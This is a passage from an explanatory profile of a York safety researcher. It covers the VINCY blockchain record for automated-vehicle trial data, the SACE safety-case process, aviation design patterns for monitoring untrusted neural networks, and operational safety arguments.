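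VINCY stores data files separately from the proof of their integrity. The files go into the InterPlanetary File System (IPFS), which spreads copies over many computers. For each file, a program calculates a hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters even one character of the file. The hash goes onto Ethereum, a public blockchain. A blockchain is a shared record that no single organisation controls and that is impractical to rewrite. The files stay off the blockchain because users pay for every byte they write to it.

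A smart contract, a program that runs on the blockchain, accepts entries only from approved accounts and records the file's name, the trial, the hash, the time and the sender. An investigator who later retrieves a file recalculates its hash and compares it with the one on the blockchain. A mismatch means the file has changed. The trial organisation also enters a list of the files it has promised to supply, so an investigator can see which are missing.

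Budel and colleagues tested the contract on a local blockchain and then on a public test network. Five people who had not worked on the project, with varying knowledge of blockchains, each did three tasks with dummy data: entering the list of required files, recording details of stored files, and checking whether a trial's data was complete and unaltered. They thought aloud as they worked and rated each problem as catastrophic, severe or cosmetic. The paper does not report how many problems were in each category.

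The researchers also generated files of various sizes and timed how long a local IPFS node took to import and retrieve them. They put the delay for an entry on the blockchain at 13.18 seconds, the average interval between Ethereum blocks in 2022, and the time to read one back at under a second. They considered both negligible compared with the time to move large files. The tests show that the design works as a prototype, but they did not include a vehicle, a real trial or an accident investigator. The researchers listed tests with trial organisations as future work.

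A simpler system could store the hashes with a regulator or the police. Budel and colleagues chose a blockchain so that nobody would have to trust a central record-keeper, which matters most when the parties may face each other in court. With either system, a hash can show that a file existed and whether it has changed, but it cannot restore the file if every copy is lost.

The record also cannot show that the data was right in the first place. If a vehicle's laser scanner is mounted two degrees out of line, it will place a pedestrian 50 m ahead about 1.7 m to one side of their true position, perhaps on the pavement instead of in the road. The file will still pass VINCY's check, because nobody has altered it. The club's guidance defines integrity as data being "correct, true and unaltered", and a hash can establish only that the data is unaltered. To detect the scanner's error, investigators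 would need other evidence, such as calibration records or a camera image from the same moment.

A person could also alter a file before submitting it. Budel and colleagues proposed that an onboard recorder submit its data automatically, which would prevent this. Automatic submission would not correct the scanner, and the list of required files would still omit data nobody had thought to ask for.

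## Safety arguments for autonomous systems, 2018 to 2026

VINCY deals with what happens after an automated vehicle has an accident, while much of Nicholson's other recent work is about showing that an autonomous system is safe enough before it is used. Such systems make decisions that a person would otherwise make, often using machine learning. He belonged to the core team of the Assuring Autonomy International Programme (AAIP), which Lloyd's Register Foundation supported from 2018 to 2024. Its successor, the Centre for Assuring Autonomy, credits him on its *Our team* page with developing York's master's module on the safety of robots and autonomous systems, which it calls the first in the world.

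Autonomy makes a safety case harder to write because conventional systems often rely on a human operator to deal with whatever the designers did not foresee. A driver who has never come across a fallen tree on a bend will still brake. Designers of driving software must prepare it for the tree, or at least for similar obstacles, and they cannot list everything a car may encounter. Even a crude description of a street, with ten features such as weather and lighting that each take one of five values, gives 5^10, or about 9.8 million, combinations.

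In *The Safety of Autonomy*, McDermid, Calinescu and colleagues argued that existing safety processes still apply but need additional methods, especially where systems use machine learning to perceive and decide. Nicholson had already co-authored a set of such methods, published by York.

### The SACE guidance

*Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)* (2022), by Hawkins, Osborne, Mike Parsons, Nicholson, John McDermid and Ibrahim Habli, sets out a process for building a safety case alongside the system. Version 1.1 (2026) added Rob Alexander as an author and mainly revised the last of the process's eight stages.

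| Stage | What the engineers do | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Operating context | Define what the system does on its own, where and in what conditions | Reports on whether the definitions are complete and detailed enough |
| 2. Hazardous scenarios | Find the decisions that could cause harm, and the circumstances in which they would | Analysis of each decision, and a check of the resulting list |
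| 3. Safe operating concept | Specify how the whole system must behave to control those scenarios | A justification for each scenario |
| 4. Safety requirements | Turn that behaviour into requirements for subsystems and components | An explanation of how the detailed requirements preserve the original intent |
| 5. Design | Choose a design that can meet the requirements | Reasons for the main decisions, and an independent review |
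| 6. Hazardous failures | Look for ways in which the chosen design could still cause harm | Safety analysis, and the changes that followed from it |
| 7. Operation out of context | Prepare for the system leaving its intended conditions | Assessments of how it recognises and crosses the boundary, and tests of its fallback plan |
| 8. Verification | Test the system or prove properties of it mathematically | Plan, log and results |

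Engineers repeat stages as they learn more and end each stage by filling in a template for part of the safety case. The safety case's main claim is that the system is sufficiently safe throughout its working life. This claim divides into one about operation inside the intended context and another about operation outside it.

For operation inside the context, the argument is that the engineers have found the hazardous scenarios, that the specified behaviour controls them, and that the system behaves as specified. Stage 7 supports the claim about operation outside the context. At several points the template also calls for a separate argument about confidence, such as reasons to believe that the list of hazardous scenarios is good enough.

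### The office robot

One of the guidance's recurring examples is a robot that delivers small packages in an office. In stage 1, the engineers specify that people will load the packages. They list the features of the building, including what the walls and doors are made of, because a laser scanner may not detect translucent material. They then describe situations the robot will meet, such as a person approaching the same corner from the other direction.

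Stage 2 examines the robot's decisions. When an object is in its path, the robot can continue, slow down, go round or stop. The analyst considers each option against both what is actually there and the robot's estimate of what is there. If the robot has not detected the object, it has no reason to go round it, and continuing leads to a collision. Stopping can also be unsafe, because a stationary robot may obstruct people.

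In one resulting hazardous scenario, the robot is following its planned path and keeps its speed and direction even though a static object is in the way. This description omits the robot's belief because a false belief is only one possible cause. The harm also depends on the surroundings. A collision that bruises an adult could break a small child's bones, and a wet floor could make the collision worse by reducing the robot's braking.

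In stage 3, the engineers write requirements for the robot as a whole, such as that it must sound a warning if a person is present while it moves. They may also define a reduced operating domain, a narrower set of conditions for use after a fault. For example, a passenger shuttle that has lost its long-range sensors might continue to a safe place at low speed.

Stage 4 passes the requirements down to the parts, and some of their intent can be lost. Suppose the robot must stop before it reaches a person. It travels at 1.5 m/s, takes half a second to react and slows by 1 m/s every second. It needs 0.75 m to react and 1.125 m to brake, or about 1.9 m, so a requirement to detect people at 2 m is sufficient at that braking rate. If a wet floor halves the rate, the robot needs 3 m and could fail to stop in time even though its sensor meets the 2 m requirement.

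For stage 5, Hawkins and colleagues recommend redundancy, but warn that identical components have the same weaknesses. Two laser scanners of the same type could both miss a glass wall. In stage 6, the engineers find this failure when they analyse the robot's object detector, and they add a different type of sensor. They must then repeat the analysis in case the change has introduced new hazards.

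Verification in stage 8 combines methods with different weaknesses. Tests use the real robot but cover only a sample of situations. Simulations can include rare or dangerous events, but engineers must show that the simulated office is realistic. A mathematical proof covers every case in a model of the robot, but the model may differ from the real machine. Hawkins and colleagues therefore advise using proofs cautiously and alongside tests.

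### Operation outside the intended context

A system may leave its intended context because conditions change suddenly, because it fails to detect the boundary, or because nobody is available to take over. For example, an agricultural robot might be safe in rain but not in snow. If rain turns to sleet and then snow, the robot may not detect when conditions have passed its safe limit.

In stage 7, engineers first describe the conditions outside the boundary as far as they can imagine them. They then show that the system can recognise the boundary with its sensors. Because sensors are slow and inexact, the system may need a stricter limit than the real one. A drone that can fly safely in winds below 15 km/h, with gusts of up to 20 km/h, might use a simple limit of 12 km/h. A system near its limit could also switch rapidly between "inside" and "outside", so it may be safer to have it treat itself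 as outside for a minimum time.

The next task is to examine each change between autonomous and other operation, inside and outside the boundary. Some changes should never happen, such as switching to autonomous control outside the boundary. The safety of others depends on timing. A ship that steers itself only in wide channels is in danger if it keeps control as the channel narrows or hands control to a crew who are not ready.

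Finally, the engineers choose a minimum risk strategy, the response that keeps the danger as low as possible. An underwater vehicle that has gone too deep can rise again, but a car in extreme weather needs another plan because it cannot change the weather. Handing control to a person is often a weak plan. Hawkins and colleagues cite evidence that drivers took about 35 seconds to stabilise a car's steering after taking over, and at 70 mph a car covers about 1.1 km in that time. People are also poor at monitoring a machine for long periods, and they lose skills they rarely use.

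### Objections to SACE

Stage 7 requires a plan for conditions outside the defined context, which partly answers the objection that nobody can foresee everything. Unforeseen situations inside that context are a harder problem. The stage 1 template includes the claim that the relevant operating scenarios are "completely and correctly identified", yet Hawkins and colleagues acknowledge that an exhaustive list is impossible for a place such as an urban street. The evidence can show at most that the engineers searched well. The design must therefore cope with some situations they did not identify, which is why stage 5 includes robustness to unexpected conditions.

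SACE also takes the definition of "sufficiently safe" as given, although there is no agreement on it. The guidance cites a consultation in which the UK's Law Commission asked whether a self-driving car should be as safe as a competent and careful driver, as safe as a driver who causes no accidents, or safer than the average driver. No option won a majority.

Hawkins (2025), in *Developing Compelling Safety Cases*, identified confirmation bias, assurance after the fact and paperwork for its own sake as weaknesses of current safety case practice in general. SACE addresses assurance after the fact by building the case during development. Its templates are less help with the other two weaknesses because they start from the claim that the system is safe, which encourages engineers to look for supporting evidence. Much then depends on how independent and critical the reviewers are.

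York researchers have since adapted the method for railways. In *Safety Analysis of Autonomous Railway Systems*, Hunter, McDermid and Burton (2024) described an approach for trains still at the concept stage and said that SACE had strongly influenced it. McDermid also co-wrote SACE, so the paper is not independent evidence that SACE is useful. It also does not show whether systems built with SACE have fewer accidents. The SACE guidance illustrates its stages with short examples but does not include a complete safety case for a real system.

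York's successor to SACE is the Balanced, Integrated and Grounded (BIG) argument, which the Centre for Assuring Autonomy (2025) announced as a way to bring together the whole safety case for an AI system, including its social and technical sides. SACE provides the part about the system in its environment, and separate York guidance covers components that use machine learning. Nicholson did not co-author the BIG argument.

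### Designing aircraft around machine learning

Engineers following SACE must justify their design, but SACE does not prescribe one. In *Architecting Safer Autonomous Aviation Systems*, Fenn, Nicholson and colleagues (2023) compared design options for aircraft and considered whether the parts around a neural network that nobody fully trusts could keep the aircraft safe. Nicholson's co-authors included Jane Fenn and Michael Wilkinson of BAE Systems and Ganesh Pai, who worked for the contractor KBR at NASA's Ames Research Center.

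Aviation's assurance levels run from A, the most rigorous, to E. For conventional software, a complex function may need only level C if a simple monitor at level A checks it. The table shows how a function that needs level A overall can be divided.

| Design pattern | How it works | Assurance levels | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single channel | The network works alone | Network A | There is no accepted way to show that it reaches this level |
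| Active monitor | A monitor can reject the network's output | Monitor A, network C | The monitor must know which outputs are valid |
| Backup | Another system takes over when the network reports a fault | Backup A, network C | The network may not detect its own errors |
| Monitor and backup | The monitor switches to a conventional backup | Monitor and backup A, network C | The switch may itself be hazardous if the two behave differently |
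| Runtime assurance | Monitors with trusted inputs can switch to one or more safe alternatives | Everything around the network A, network at least C | The monitors must detect every failure in all conditions |
| Value overriding | A safe value replaces an uncertain estimate | No division given | The network may be confident and wrong |
| Function modification | A further calculation corrects the network's output | No division given | The calculation cannot correct an object the network missed |
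| Input partitioning | The network handles some inputs and a conventional channel handles the rest | All parts A | The network gets no reduction in its level |

With conventional software, the backup pattern can have the main function at level A and the backup at level C. Fenn and colleagues suggest reversing these levels for machine learning, so that the backup, which engineers understand better, has to meet the stricter level.

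The division of levels also depends on engineers knowing roughly how often the complex part fails. Suppose a network gives a dangerous output once in 1,000 flight hours and the limit for the whole function is 10⁻⁹ per hour. The monitor may miss only one dangerous output in a million, because 10⁻³ × 10⁻⁶ = 10⁻⁹. Without the network's failure rate, engineers cannot work out how good the monitor must be. Fenn and colleagues found no broadly accepted method for determining that rate.

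The monitor may also be hard to build. A simple one can check that a speed is within a plausible range, but it cannot detect an aircraft that the network missed in a camera image. Many monitors that detect unfamiliar images use machine learning themselves, so they have the same assurance problem. Fenn and colleagues wrote that runtime assurance has worked well in aviation, but they doubted whether monitors could detect every failure of a neural network.

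Function modification has a similar limit. One version enlarges the box that a network draws around an object, by an amount engineers calculate from the network's accuracy in training. This can compensate for a box that is slightly out of place, but not for an object the network fails to detect, because then there is no box to enlarge.

In a collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, designers used input partitioning to divide inputs between neural networks and a large lookup table. The networks processed most inputs, which saved memory and power, and the table remained available for those the networks handled badly. But the networks and the table were each solely responsible for their share of the inputs, so partitioning did not reduce the assurance the networks needed.

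Fenn and colleagues concluded that the established patterns remain valid in principle but need changes for machine learning, and that some newer ones may be unsuitable for the most critical functions. They recommended a catalogue of patterns for systems with untrusted components, a framework for judging whether a pattern suits a given system, and standard arguments to go with each pattern. They based their conclusions on reasoning about the designs and on published work, and ran no new experiments. The paper helps engineers identify what they would have to prove, but it does not show that any pattern makes a particular neural network safe enough to fly.

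### Safety arguments for systems in use

SACE covers the work done before a system enters service, though many of its assumptions can fail later. In *A New Approach to Creating Clear Operational Safety Arguments*, Fenn, Hawkins and Nicholson (2024) pointed out that much of the guidance on safety cases also focuses on design. Operators may then receive a safety case full of design details they do not need and may find confusing.

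Their solution was the operational claim point, which links a design-stage argument about risk to the arguments and evidence from operation. Fenn, Hawkins and Nicholson (2025) developed the idea through practical cases in *Practical Examples of a New Approach to Creating Clear Operational Safety Cases*. The link lets operators concentrate on the part of the safety case that concerns them while keeping it connected to the design.

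In a hypothetical example, the office robot's designers might argue that it will detect people at 3 m as long as the scanner's window is clean. The office manager would not need the analysis of the scanner, but would need to know that staff must clean the window every morning and record it. A claim point would connect those records to the argument about collisions. If staff missed a week, the manager would know that this was a safety problem, and the engineers would know which part of their argument no longer held.

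The 2024 paper's title adapts that of an earlier paper by Hawkins, Kelly and colleagues, *A New Approach to Creating Clear Safety Arguments*. They separated the argument that a system is safe from the argument that the evidence deserves confidence, because combining the two made the reasoning hard to follow and led to unnecessary material. The later papers apply a similar separation to design and operation.

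Claim points answer the objection that a safety case is of little use to the people who run the system. Like the avionics contracts of 2003, they cover only the assumptions that designers have noticed. They also depend on staff keeping honest records and on someone acting when the records reveal a problem.

### Electromagnetic disturbance and present position

Nicholson also published papers in 2022 and 2023 on electromagnetic disturbance, which can make electronics malfunction. A strong radio signal, for example, might affect two supposedly independent sensors at once. The Centre for Assuring Autonomy lists including this risk in safety assurance as one of his research interests.

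York's web pages describe Nicholson's position differently. The department's list for the group, as of 29 May 2026, gives his rank as Reader. The University of York's *High Integrity Systems Research Group* page, as of 26 July 2026, lists him under "Other affiliates" with the label "Teaching & Scholarship" and no rank. The two entries are compatible, since the label may describe the type of post. The Centre for Assuring Autonomy's team page, as of 13 August 2026, lists him as Reader in System Safety Engineering and a director of the Safety-Critical Systems Club. It also lists him as an author of ARP 4754A and of PAS 1882, the British specification on data from automated vehicle trials.
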